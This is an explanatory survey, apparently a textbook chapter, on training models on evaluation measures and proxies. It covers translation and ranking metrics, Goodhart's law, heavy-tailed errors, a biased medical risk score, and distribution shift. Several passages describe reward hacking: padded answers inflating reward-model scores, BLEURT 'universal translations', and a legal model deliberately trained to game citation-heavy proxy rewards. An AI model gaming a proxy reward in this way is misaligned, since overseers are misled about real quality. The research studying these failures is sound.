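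Some of these unexpected results may be due to chance. When Cer and colleagues repeated the Chinese training five times from different starting points, the BLEU:4 scores had a standard deviation of 0.38 for systems trained on BLEU:3 and 0.29 for those trained on BLEU:4. The 0.72 gap in the table is about 1.5 times the standard deviation of a difference between two such runs. The results for WER varied more, with a standard deviation of 1.21, so the 0.1 gap between training on WER and training on TER is too small to be meaningful. The gap of more than five points in TER between training on TER and training on BLEU:4 is too large to dismiss as chance.

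The training data provide better evidence that the result was not due to chance alone. Even on these data, the system with the highest BLEU:4 score was trained on longer runs of words, using BLEU:5 for Chinese and BLEU:6 for Arabic. A perfect search for the highest BLEU:4 score would have done at least as well on the training data as training on any other objective, so the search must have stopped at a poor local optimum. This is the optimisation error in Bottou and Bousquet's three-part split. On the Chinese test data, BLEU:3 overtook BLEU:5, and Cer and colleagues suspect that training on longer runs encourages overfitting.

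### Which translations did people prefer?

A system trained on one measure can do very badly on another. The system trained on METEOR scored more than 13 points worse on TER than the system trained on TER itself. METEOR's standard settings reward covering the reference's words much more than avoiding unnecessary ones, so they favour longer translations, and TER counts every surplus word as an edit. Weighting coverage and avoidance equally, as in the last row of the table, removed most of the difference. Systems trained on BLEU, NIST or the balanced version of METEOR generally did reasonably well on all the measures.

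Cer and colleagues also showed pairs of translations to paid online workers, using the first 200 test sentences in each language and three judgments for each pair. Three of the 25 comparisons between systems were statistically significant. For Chinese, the workers preferred training on BLEU:4 over training on TERp, an extension of TER, for 57.5% of sentences. They also preferred training on a version of METEOR designed for ranking translations over training on TERp, for 60%. But for Arabic, they preferred training on BLEU:4 over training on that version of METEOR, for 62%. The 57.5% result is the weakest of the three, with a p-value of 0.02, and one result that strong could easily arise by chance among 25 comparisons.

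Earlier studies had found that TER and TERp agreed with human judgments better than BLEU did, and Och had assumed that training on better measures would lead directly to better translations. Human preferences showed no sign of this for TERp. Cer and colleagues suggest one reason, based on the scores. TER differs from WER by allowing words to move, which makes it better for evaluating finished translations, but training on TER and WER gave nearly the same system. The translation model may have lacked the features it needed to learn which reorderings were acceptable, and so been unable to use the extra detail in TER.

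### Measures that ignore most of a list

Search engines raise a different problem, because some of the measures that best describe what a user sees don't use most of the training data. Suppose a search returns six pages, three of them relevant. The table shows the scores for three possible orders.

| Ranks of the relevant pages | Precision at 3 | Average precision | NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 and 6 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
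| 1, 3 and 4 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| 2, 3 and 6 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.70 |

Precision at 3 is the share of the top three pages that are relevant, though real search engines more often use precision at 10. Average precision is the mean of the precision at each relevant page's rank, so for the first order it is (1/1 + 2/3 + 3/6)/3. NDCG is the sum of a credit of 1/log₂(r + 1) for each relevant page, where r is the page's rank, divided by the total for the best possible order. It can also give more credit to highly relevant pages than to slightly relevant ones. Precision at 3 is the same for all three orders, but average precision and NDCG differ between them.

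LambdaRank, a method for training on such measures, takes pairs of pages of which one is relevant and the other is not. It pushes their scores apart with a force of

|change in the measure if the two pages swapped places| / (1 + eᵒ)

where o is the relevant page's score minus the other's. The second factor comes from the logarithmic loss and supplies a smooth slope. To train on a different measure, developers only have to change the first factor. In 2009, Donmez, Svore and Burges, in *On the Local Optimality of LambdaRank*, showed that the method works with four common measures.

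*The whens and hows of learning to rank for web search* (Macdonald, Santos and Ounis, 2012) reports that matching the training measure to the test measure gave the best results when there was enough training data. Other researchers objected that there may never be enough. If a search returns 100 pages, they form 4,950 pairs, and only 900 of those have one page in the top ten and the other outside it. Swapping any other pair leaves precision at 10 unchanged, so LambdaRank learns nothing from that pair when trained on this measure. Yet a page ranked 40th in training may resemble one that could reach the top ten in a new search. Average precision changes whenever a relevant page and an irrelevant one swap places anywhere in the list, so training on it lets LambdaRank learn from pairs outside the top ten too.

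The objectors tested this on data from a commercial search engine, with 382 features for each page and 2,000 training queries. Training on average precision gave significantly higher precision at 10 on new queries than training on precision at 10 itself. The advantage remained with 30,000 queries. With only two features, the choice of training measure made no difference, presumably because such a simple model needs little information to train.

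They then checked whether a poor search for the optimum could explain the result, as it could for BLEU:4. They made thousands of small random changes to each trained model's weights and counted how often precision at 10 rose. On the training queries, it rose less often for the model trained on precision at 10 than for the one trained on average precision, which suggests that the first model was closer to the optimum. On the test queries, the reverse was true. Training on precision at 10 therefore seems to have given worse results because that measure used too little of the data, much as the sample median is a less accurate estimate than the sample mean on normal data.

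The two sides may disagree less than it appears. *New Insights into Metric Optimization for Ranking-based Recommendation* (Li, Urbano and Hanjalic, 2021) notes that Donmez and colleagues had found a similar exception, in which training on NDCG for the whole list gave a significantly better NDCG for the top ten than training on NDCG for the top ten alone.

### Later trials on ranking

In their own trials on two collections of web pages, Macdonald and colleagues compared training on NDCG with training on expected reciprocal rank (ERR). ERR is based on a user who reads down the list and tends to stop after finding a good page, which describes users more realistically than NDCG does. Training on NDCG still worked better, even when ERR was the test measure.

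In *Extending Average Precision to Graded Relevance Judgments*, Robertson, Kanoulas and Yilmaz (2010) tried to make average precision more informative. The ordinary version treats a slightly relevant page and a perfect one alike. Their graded version assumes that users differ in how relevant a page must be before they count it as relevant, and averages over those thresholds. They chose the share of users at each threshold to make the measure as informative as possible. Models trained on it did better than models trained on average precision or NDCG, even when judged by those two measures.

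Li and colleagues tested this in recommender systems, using four data sets that included purchases from Amazon and scientific articles. One of the measures was reciprocal rank, which is 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant item, so relevant items after the first don't affect it. Training on reciprocal rank gave significantly worse results than training on any other objective tested, even when reciprocal rank was the test measure.

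They also tried rank-biased precision, which assumes that a user goes on from each item to the next with probability p. An item at rank 20 has 38% of the weight of the top item if p is 0.95, but only 1.4% if p is 0.8. With LambdaRank, training on the version with p = 0.95 gave the best average results on all six measures, including the version with p = 0.8. Training on the version with p = 0.8 was the worst choice apart from reciprocal rank. On one of the four data sets, though, training with p = 0.95 did no better than training on NDCG or average precision.

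Training on a more informative measure does not always give better results, though. In *Optimize What You Evaluate With*, Yu (2020) trained neural networks on four measures, using about 30,000 queries and 3.7 million pages. The method calculates the pages' exact ranks but needs an artificial slope for them, because ranks change in jumps. Yu tried three ways of constructing that slope. The table gives NDCG for the top five pages, which Yu also used to choose the settings.

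| Trained on | First slope | Second slope | Third slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.4363 | 0.4587 | 0.4628 |
| Average precision | 0.4337 | 0.4606 | 0.4646 |
| ERR | 0.4418 | 0.4451 | 0.4551 |
| NDCG | 0.4565 | 0.4568 | 0.4604 |

Despite the advice in the title, training on NDCG gave the best NDCG with only one of the three slopes. With the other two, training on average precision gave significantly better NDCG. Informativeness can't easily explain this, because NDCG used all five grades of relevance in the data, while precision and average precision used only relevant or not relevant. Yu thinks the improved slopes helped those two measures more. How training approximated the measure mattered more than the choice of measure, since changing the slope raised the result for average precision by 0.031, about three times the largest gap between any two measures in the last column.

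Yu's networks trained on NDCG beat networks trained on three common ranking losses that are not based on any particular measure. But LambdaMART, a method that combines many decision trees, reached 0.4776, higher than any of the networks. *Which Tricks Are Important for Learning to Rank?* (2022) reports a more favourable result for training on the measure itself. It adapts an existing training method to optimize any ranking measure, and the adapted version beat its competitors on some measures.

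### Training a classifier for accuracy

The search along straight lines that works for 15 weights is impractical for a neural network with millions. Karpukhin, Dereka and Kolesnikov (2022), in *EXACT*, found a way to train networks on accuracy by adding random noise to their scores. Accuracy itself changes in jumps, but the probability of a right answer under noise changes smoothly. With two classes, it is

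P(right) = Φ( t / (σ√2) )

where t is the true class's score minus the other's, σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If t is 1, this probability is 0.53 when σ is 10 and 0.76 when σ is 1. As σ approaches zero, it approaches 1 for every right answer and 0 for every wrong one, so its average becomes the ordinary accuracy. Training begins with a lot of noise, which makes the slope more useful, and gradually reduces it. The finished model makes its predictions without noise.

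A small example illustrates the advantage of training on accuracy. It has three points, at −0.25, 0 and 0.25, and only the last is in the positive class. The model has one parameter, a threshold b. Any b between 0 and 0.25 classifies all three points correctly, and training on accuracy finds 0.125. The logarithmic loss is lowest at 0.7 and the hinge loss between 0.75 and 1, so both misclassify the positive point. This result depends on the scale of the scores being fixed. If the model could also learn a weight that multiplies the scores, the logarithmic loss would separate the points too.

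On real data, Karpukhin and colleagues compared linear models on ten tabular data sets. Training for accuracy gave the best training accuracy on nine of the ten, counting ties, but the best test accuracy on only six. A standard implementation of logistic regression, which minimises the logarithmic loss with a different optimiser, had the best or joint best test accuracy on seven. On the seven data sets where the methods did not all tie, training for accuracy did best on three and the logarithmic loss on four. On a data set of printing faults, training for accuracy reached 87.4% accuracy on the training data and 77.2% on the test data, compared with 80.3% and 72.8% for the logarithmic loss with the same optimiser. More than half of that training gain remained on the test data, but on other data sets a lead in training often disappeared.

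With image networks, training for accuracy did best in seven of 12 comparisons, which covered four data sets and three optimisers. The hinge loss did best in three and the logarithmic loss in two. On CIFAR-100, with the usual optimiser, replacing the logarithmic loss with the accuracy loss raised test accuracy from 80.18% to 80.71%. Keeping the logarithmic loss and switching to a better optimiser raised it to 82.40%, and making both changes raised it to 82.68%. Training for accuracy therefore gave a small gain, which was about half as large with the better optimiser.

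The best loss can also change during training. Developers usually judge speech and handwriting recognisers by word error rate. In 2013, researchers compared two other measures as losses for training them, squared error and logarithmic loss. Networks that started from random weights did not reach a good solution with squared error. But after the researchers had trained their best systems on logarithmic loss, a few more rounds with squared error lowered the word error rate from 30.9% to 30.5% for speech and from 22.7% to 21.9% for handwriting.

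### How the trials bear on the two claims

These trials compare trained models with one another, not with the same models before training, so they were not designed to test whether training on a measure improves performance on it. They are compatible with that claim even where models trained on another objective scored higher on the measure. A system trained on reciprocal rank can improve at reciprocal rank and still do worse at it than one trained on average precision.

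Training on the evaluation measure is not always the best choice, and the failures call for different remedies. A better search might have improved the results of training on BLEU:4, whereas training on precision at 10 needed more data or a more informative substitute. The size of the failures is harder to judge. Robertson, Li, Yu, Karpukhin and their colleagues were all testing their own measures or methods, and researchers have more reason to publish a new loss when it improves on existing ones. Cer and colleagues compared measures that others had designed. They found large gains from choosing the right family of measures, but no consistent gain from training on the exact measure used for evaluation.

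Developers can choose an objective for one project without knowing whether training on the evaluation measure helps in general. They can train a model on each plausible objective and keep the one that scores best on validation data by the measure they care about, even if no model was trained on that measure.

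## What happens when the measure only stands in for what people want?

In the translation and ranking trials, researchers could calculate the measure they cared about, but often nobody can. A hospital may want to find the patients who most need help, and a news site may want readable summaries, but neither has a direct measurement of what it wants. Developers then train on a proxy, a measurable quantity that tends to correlate with the one they want, as past medical bills do with need. A proxy differs from a surrogate loss like the hinge loss, which developers choose for mathematical convenience and can check against the real measure afterwards. If developers have only the proxy, a model can improve on every measure they check without getting better at what they wanted.

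### Goodhart's law

This problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once policymakers use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its best-known form in 1997, which is that a measure stops working well once people aim for it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) point out in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that overfitting can count as an instance. The training loss is a proxy for the risk, and it can become a worse proxy as training lowers it.

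*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, which often occur together. In the simplest, regressional Goodhart, a high proxy score comes partly from true value and partly from error, so selecting for a high score also selects for error. If developers train a thousand spam filters and keep the one with the fewest mistakes on a test set, its score is probably due partly to quality and partly to luck.

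Extremal Goodhart occurs when the proxy tracks the goal over the observed range but not beyond it. Manheim and Garrabrant's example from machine learning is underfitting, where developers fit a simple curve because the more complicated terms hardly matter in their data. Suppose a crop's yield is 10x − x² for x units of fertiliser, and the training data cover only x between 0 and 1. The best straight line is 9x + 0.17, which is never off by more than 0.17 in that range. A farmer who can use up to ten units and picks the amount with the highest predicted yield will use all ten. The line predicts a yield of about 90, but the true yield is zero. *Embedded Agency* (2019) adds that weak optimisation may give no sign of this failure, because it stays within the range where the proxy works.

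In causal Goodhart, someone changes the proxy in a way that doesn't change the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes how this could affect a reward model, which is trained on human judgments to score answers. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so the reward model may learn to use length as a sign of quality. Padding an answer then raises its score without adding information. Manheim and Garrabrant reserve the term "causal" for interventions like padding. Picking the longest of several existing answers is regressional Goodhart, because it selects on an imperfect correlation.

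Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with their own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant mention a story in which British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people responded by breeding cobras. Similarly, a spammer who knew that a filter trained on Spambase treated "george" as a sign of good mail could add the word to every message.

### The best of a thousand

The regressional mechanism is simple enough to calculate. Suppose each of 1,000 candidates has a true value G, and the proxy is

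M = G + ξ

where ξ is a measurement error. G and ξ are independent, and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The candidates could be job applicants, drafts of an essay or trained models.

The proxy has a variance of 2 and so a standard deviation of 1.41. On average, the largest of 1,000 standard normal draws is 3.24, so the highest proxy score is 1.41 × 3.24, or 4.58. To find how much of that is true value, use the rule for normal variables

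E[G | M = m] = ρ² · m

where ρ is the correlation between G and M. Here ρ² is the variance of G divided by the variance of M, which is one half. The winner's expected true value is therefore 2.29, and the other 2.29 is error. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) applies the same rule to citation counts, and concludes that the most cited paper may be worth much less than its citations suggest.

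Selecting on the score still works, even though the score is misleading. A candidate chosen at random has an expected true value of 0, and the candidate with the highest true value of the thousand has an expected 3.24, so selecting by the proxy achieves 71% of the possible gain. Selecting from more candidates helps further, and the best of a million by proxy has an expected true value of 3.44.

*Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives a general formula for the overestimate when one noisy score picks the best of N candidates:

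overestimate = √( V · (1 − λ) ) · m_N

V is the variance of the error, λ is the share of the score's variance that comes from true value, and m_N is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. If a thousand spam filters err on 7% of emails on average and each is tested on 1,600 emails, the sampling error of each test score has a standard deviation of 0.64 percentage points. For simplicity, this example assumes that the filters' sampling errors are independent. If all the filters are equally good, λ is 0 and the best-scoring filter will seem to err on only 4.9% of emails, by luck. If their true error rates also vary with a standard deviation of 0.64 points, λ is one half, and the best-scoring filter will seem to err on 4.1% of emails but will really err on 5.5%.

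### When the error has a heavy tail

The even split between value and error depends on the normal distribution, which makes very large values so rare that a high total is more likely to come from two fairly large numbers than from one enormous one. Extreme values are much more common under a heavy-tailed distribution. Suppose the true value is still normally distributed, but the error exceeds any x above 1 with probability 1/x³. The error then exceeds 10 with a probability of one in 1,000, while the probability that the true value and the error both exceed 5 is about two in a billion. Almost every candidate with a proxy score above 10 therefore scored that high because of error alone, and its true value is about average.

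An artificial example shows how the gain can grow and then vanish. Suppose the proxy measures 99.9% of candidates perfectly and gives the other 0.1% a random number between 100 and 1,000, unrelated to their true value. The table compares the winner's expected true value in this example with that in the earlier case of normally distributed errors.

| Number of candidates | Normal errors | Rare faulty readings |
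|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

With up to 100 candidates, the faulty instrument is the better proxy because it usually makes no errors. With 10,000 candidates, at least one almost certainly has a faulty reading, and that candidate is chosen. Choosing the candidate with the highest reading is then no better than choosing at random.

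Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version for the case where people accept every candidate whose proxy score exceeds a threshold. If the error is independent of the true value and has a heavy tail, sufficiently heavier than the true value's, then raising the threshold eventually brings the average true value of the accepted candidates back to the average of all candidates. If the error's tail instead falls faster than any exponential curve and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the accepted candidates rises without limit as the threshold rises.

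El-Mhamdi and Hoang studied the case where true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the errors are exponentially distributed, the expected true value rises with the proxy score and then levels off, because past a certain point a higher score gives no more information about the true value. They call this weak Goodhart. If the errors follow a power law, as in the 1/x³ example, the expected true value rises and then falls back to the average. Among the top candidates, the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated, which they call strong Goodhart. This happens because a candidate with a low true value needs a larger error to pass a given threshold, and under a power law, the larger the error needed, the further it tends to overshoot. The lowest-value candidates that pass therefore tend to have the highest scores.

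A measure can correlate strongly with the true goal overall and still favor a version far worse than the best one available. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated 100,000 versions of a recommendation algorithm, using a measure that underestimated how addictive the content would be. The measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal, but the version that did best on the measure scored 986 on the goal, while the best available version scored 56,539.

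These results mostly assume that the error is independent of the true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption. If value and error are jointly normal and the value varies more than the error, selection keeps raising the expected true value whatever the correlation between them. But they construct a heavy-tailed case in which low-value candidates tend to have the largest errors. Selection then drives the true value towards its minimum, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter, so a heavier tail is not always worse.

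In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) analyse the common practice of generating N answers with a language model and keeping the one that a reward model scores highest. They assume that true value has an upper limit, as it does when an answer is simply right or wrong. If the reward model's errors are normally distributed, the expected value of the chosen answer rises towards that limit as N grows. With Laplace errors, it levels off below the limit, and with heavy-tailed errors it returns to the average. If normal errors vary most for bad answers, however, those answers get most of the extreme scores, and picking the highest-scoring answer can be worse than picking at random.

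So far, such failures seem uncommon in practice. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers to each question. In six of the 65 combinations, the answers with scores in the top eighth were correct less often than average. All six involved the same programming task. With one reward model, the share of correct programs was highest when the top-scoring program was chosen from two, and 5.9 percentage points lower when it was chosen from 32. With three others, any selection by score made the results worse.

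Kwa and colleagues directly examined the scores from two reward models and found them consistent with light tails. This suggests that the errors are light-tailed too, although the researchers think the errors are probably not independent of true value.

Developers often limit the damage from a flawed reward by penalising a model for moving far from its starting point, as measured by KL divergence, a standard way to compare two distributions. Kwa and colleagues prove that this can fail when the reward has a heavy tail, because a model can behave as before almost all the time and very occasionally produce an output with an enormous score. This can raise its average reward by any amount while the divergence stays close to zero. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that keeping the best of n answers is safer for a broad class of such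 rewards, because the average score can grow no faster than a power of log n.

### Medical costs as a proxy for need

Tails matter most when people select a few extreme cases, but a proxy can also fail throughout its range if its errors follow a pattern. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues documented this in a commercial product that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. Health systems apply such tools to about 200 million people a year, according to industry estimates.

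The programme offers patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Each year the software gives every patient a risk score. Patients above the 97th percentile qualify automatically, and doctors consider those above the 55th. The developers wanted to predict need, but they trained the model to predict a patient's total medical costs in the following year, using insurance claims from the year before. The inputs did not include race.

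Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores, insurance claims and health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Among patients with the same score, Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, according to laboratory results and other clinical measurements.

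The model did well on its training objective, predicting costs, for both groups. Among patients with the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers to getting care, even for people with insurance, and to lower trust and unequal treatment within the health system. Any model that predicts costs accurately will therefore underestimate the needs of Black patients, even with a bigger data set or a better optimiser.

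The researchers simulated a fairer threshold to estimate the effect on enrolment. They repeatedly replaced healthier White patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the share of Black patients in the automatic group from 17.7% to 46.5%. The higher figure is a simulated result of equal treatment at the threshold, and no retrained model achieved it.

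They then trained three models of their own, which differed only in the label, on two thirds of the patients and tested them on the rest. The table shows the share of each quantity accounted for by the 3% of patients with the highest predicted risk. Avoidable costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Trained to predict | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
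|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on the quantity it had learned to predict, as expected from the best-choice claim, but the purpose claim failed. The three models differed only moderately in how well they found expensive or sick patients, yet the share of Black patients in the top group nearly doubled from the first model to the last. Developers who compared the models only by overall accuracy could easily have missed this difference.

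Doctors' judgment corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. The share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had enrolled patients at random from each score level at the same rates, and 29.2% if it had enrolled the patients with the worst predicted health.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. In its data, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, it kept the model and the inputs but trained on an index that combined health and costs. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, an 84% reduction.

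A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy. It gives mild and severe conditions the same weight, and a patient with many conditions may not be the one a nurse could help most. The programme is based on the assumption that the sickest patients benefit most, which Obermeyer and colleagues did not test. But the laboratory results make it unlikely that the gap comes only from how doctors record diagnoses.

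### Text written for a score

Measures of text have a different weakness in that a model can produce text that the designers of the measure didn't anticipate. ROUGE scores a summary by its overlap with one that a person wrote. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, so it gives full marks to "mat the on sat cat the" if the human summary is "the cat sat on the mat". ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both summaries in the same order.

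ROUGE, like accuracy, changes in jumps, so developers train on it with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own summaries and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The task is still supervised in the sense that each training article comes with a human summary. *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017) compared this method with ordinary training on the human summaries and with a mixture of the two. Five online workers rated each summary of 100 news articles without knowing which system had written it.

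The model trained only on ROUGE had the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores and the least readable summaries. The model trained on the mixture produced the most readable and relevant summaries, and its ROUGE scores were still higher than those of the model trained the ordinary way. ROUGE was therefore a useful training objective as long as another objective kept the language readable.

A measure trained on human ratings can also fail. BLEURT is a neural network that rates translations by comparing them with a person's translation. *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (2023) examines such measures through minimum risk training, which adjusts a translation system to raise the expected score of several translations it proposes. The "universal translations" are sentences that BLEURT rates highly whatever the original text is, so a system can score well by producing one of them every time. This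 looks like extremal Goodhart, because ordinary translation systems don't produce such sentences, and comparing BLEURT with human ratings of ordinary translations would not reveal the problem. In 2010, Cer and colleagues found a milder version, when training on a measure that agreed well with human judgments did not produce translations that people preferred.

In *Better Call Reward* (2026), researchers deliberately trained a legal-reasoning model to maximize a proxy reward for surface features such as citations and legal jargon. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, the proxy reward climbed from −0.5 to 1.7, which would have looked like success to a developer who saw only the proxy. The true reward, which depends on correct answers, stayed close to zero. It averaged 0.03 in the second half of training, while the proxy averaged 1.02.

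### A student that outperforms its teacher

Training on flawed labels can also produce a model that is more accurate than its labels. Suppose a person labels emails correctly 80% of the time and makes mistakes at random. Among emails that look alike, about 80% will have the right label, so a model with enough data learns to give the right label a probability of 0.8. If it always picks the most probable label, it labels every email correctly. If the person instead mislabels every email that contains the word "meeting", the model will learn to do the same.

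Burns and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI tested how far this goes with language models in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They wanted an analogy for a future in which people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, used it to label new examples, and fine-tuned a larger model on those labels. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the larger model on correct labels, which gave an estimate of the best score it could reach. Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

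PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best score − teacher's score)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 70%, and the same large model trained on correct labels 80%, then the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 50%. A student that only matches its teacher has a PGR of zero.

On a set of language tasks, GPT-4 recovered about half of the gap when its teacher was a model at the level of the much smaller GPT-2. Adding a term to the loss that rewarded the student for confident predictions, even when they contradicted the teacher, raised this to nearly 80%. When the task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, plain fine-tuning recovered only about 10% of the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing when the teacher was very weak.

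Burns and colleagues think this happens because the large model already has most of the relevant ability from pretraining, so the weak labels mainly need to indicate which task to perform. But the student is trained to agree with the teacher, and if it did so perfectly, it would copy every mistake and its PGR would be zero. This began to happen in the experiments. When the student was much stronger than the teacher, its accuracy on the correct labels sometimes rose and then fell within a single pass through the training data. Stopping at the peak would have helped, but finding the peak requires correct labels.

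Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explain the gain mathematically for squared error. Suppose the set of models that the student can learn is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members, and suppose it contains the truth. If the student is the member of that set closest to the teacher, then

student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement between student and teacher

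where each term is an average squared difference. If the teacher's error is 0.10 and the disagreement is 0.04, the student's error is at most 0.06. The student improves on the teacher to the extent that it is unable to imitate it. A network large enough to reproduce all the teacher's labels could bring the disagreement to zero, and the guaranteed gain would disappear. This fits the decline that Burns and colleagues saw as training went on.

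The research group EleutherAI reproduced the basic effect with open models in 2024. Burns and colleagues themselves give two reasons why it might not extend to human supervisors. The pretraining text contains many examples of people doing similar tasks, which may make the ability unusually easy to bring out. Human mistakes may also be easier for a very capable model to predict than a small model's mistakes were for GPT-4, so the model may learn to predict what the labeller would say instead of what is true.

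### When optimising a proxy still helps

According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), optimising the measure remains useful when the true value has a heavier tail than the error. For example, if a few candidates are a thousand times better than the rest and errors are modest, a very high score almost certainly belongs to one of those few.

When the error has the heavier tail, developers can still benefit from the proxy if they optimise it less. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rough rule for such errors is that a proxy whose correlation with the goal is 0.99 can be used to choose the top 14% of candidates, but not a smaller group. To choose the top 1% safely, they would want a correlation of 0.99995. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, in a more abstract model of agents that maximise a reward, that a sufficiently capable agent with an imperfect proxy causes a catastrophe unless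 the proxy contains an enormous amount of information about what people want. But even a proxy with little information can improve on the present situation if the agent's abilities are limited enough. The paper calls this "Goldilocks' law".

Limiting optimisation would not have fixed the hospital's risk scores, because costs understated Black patients' needs at ordinary scores as well as extreme ones. Random labelling errors are easier to fix, since more data averages them out. Systematic errors require either better labels or a model that cannot learn their pattern or is not trained long enough to do so.

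Developers can find a safe amount of optimisation by checking the true value on a sample. Gui and colleagues used half of their questions to see whether the top-scoring answers were correct less often than average and, if so, to choose a smaller maximum N. They then tested that maximum on the other half. Compared with always taking the best of 32, it raised the share of correct answers by 9.2 percentage points in the six combinations with bad tails and by 0.85 points across all 65 combinations. The method needs answers already checked for correctness, and it cannot assess values of N larger than the number of answers in the sample.

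## What happens when the model is used on data unlike its training data?

A model trained on the right measure can still do badly if the examples change. The guarantees for a finite set of models assume that training and new examples come from the same distribution, but a spam filter trained on one company's mail in 1999 would soon have to classify other people's mail and new kinds of spam. Researchers call this a distribution shift. Whether a lower training loss still leads to a better score after a shift depends on what changed and which patterns the model learned.

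### What can change

In a covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the probability of each label for a given input does not. For example, a spam filter's new user may get more personal mail and less work mail than the old user, but any given message is equally likely to be spam for either of them.

In a label shift, the frequency of each class changes but each class looks the same as before. Spam makes up 39% of Spambase. Suppose it makes up 10% of a new user's mail, and the filter gives a message a spam probability of 0.6. On the old mail, the odds that this message is spam are 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The correction multiplies these odds by the ratio of the overall odds of spam in the new mail to those in the old mail, which is (0.1/0.9) / (0.39/0.61), or about 0.17. The corrected odds are 0.26, which is a probability of 0.21, so the message should go to the inbox. This correction needs no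 retraining, as long as the filter's probabilities were accurate on the old mail.

The relation between input and label can change too, for example when different people label the two sets of emails. Tian (2024) bounds the error after a shift, using separate terms for a change in the inputs and a change in the labelling rule.

### Reweighting the training examples

Under a covariate shift, developers can estimate the risk on the new distribution from the old examples. Let p(x) and q(x) be the probabilities of input x in training and in use, and let L(x) be a model's expected loss on that input. Then

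Σ q(x) · L(x) = Σ p(x) · [ q(x)/p(x) ] · L(x)

The left side is the risk in use. The right side is an average over the training distribution, with each loss weighted by q(x)/p(x). Training on the weighted losses, called importance weighting, is therefore empirical risk minimisation for the new distribution.

Suppose the training mail is 90% work and 10% personal, the new user's mail is 20% work and 80% personal, and there are two filters to choose from.

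| | Error on work mail | Error on personal mail | Error on training mix | Error on new mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 2% | 20% | 3.8% | 16.4% |
| Filter B | 6% | 5% | 5.9% | 5.2% |

Ordinary training picks filter A. The weights are 0.2/0.9, or 0.22, for work mail and 0.8/0.1, or 8, for personal mail. Among 1,000 training emails, filter A makes 18 mistakes on work mail and 20 on personal mail, so its weighted error is (18 × 0.22 + 20 × 8)/1,000, or 16.4%. Filter B's weighted error is 5.2%, so weighted training correctly picks filter B.

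The method fails if some new inputs could never have appeared in training, because p(x) is then zero and no training example can represent them. Mohri's *Advanced Machine Learning* lecture slides list this overlap between training and new inputs as a condition, along with an unchanged labelling rule. Even with overlap, extreme weights make the estimate unreliable. By a standard formula, a weighted set is as informative as (Σw)² / Σw² equally weighted examples, which is about 155 for the 1,000 emails in the example above. If only one of the 1,000 had been personal, its weight would be 800, and the formula would give fewer than two.

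Weighting is also sometimes unnecessary. If the family contained a filter that misclassified 2% of work mail and 5% of personal mail, that filter would have the lowest error on both mixes. With enough data, a covariate shift changes which model is best only if the family is misspecified.

### A bound for a new domain

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound that needs no weights and lets the labelling rule change. Call the training data the source, S, and the new data the target, T. For every model h in a family, the error rates satisfy

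R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + ½ · d(S, T) + λ

The divergence d measures how different the source and target inputs are, based on disagreements between models in this family. It is twice the largest difference, over all pairs of models, between how often the two models disagree on source inputs and how often they disagree on target inputs. Developers can estimate d without labels by training a classifier to tell source emails from target ones by whether a pair of models disagrees on them. If the best such classifier is wrong half the time, d is zero.

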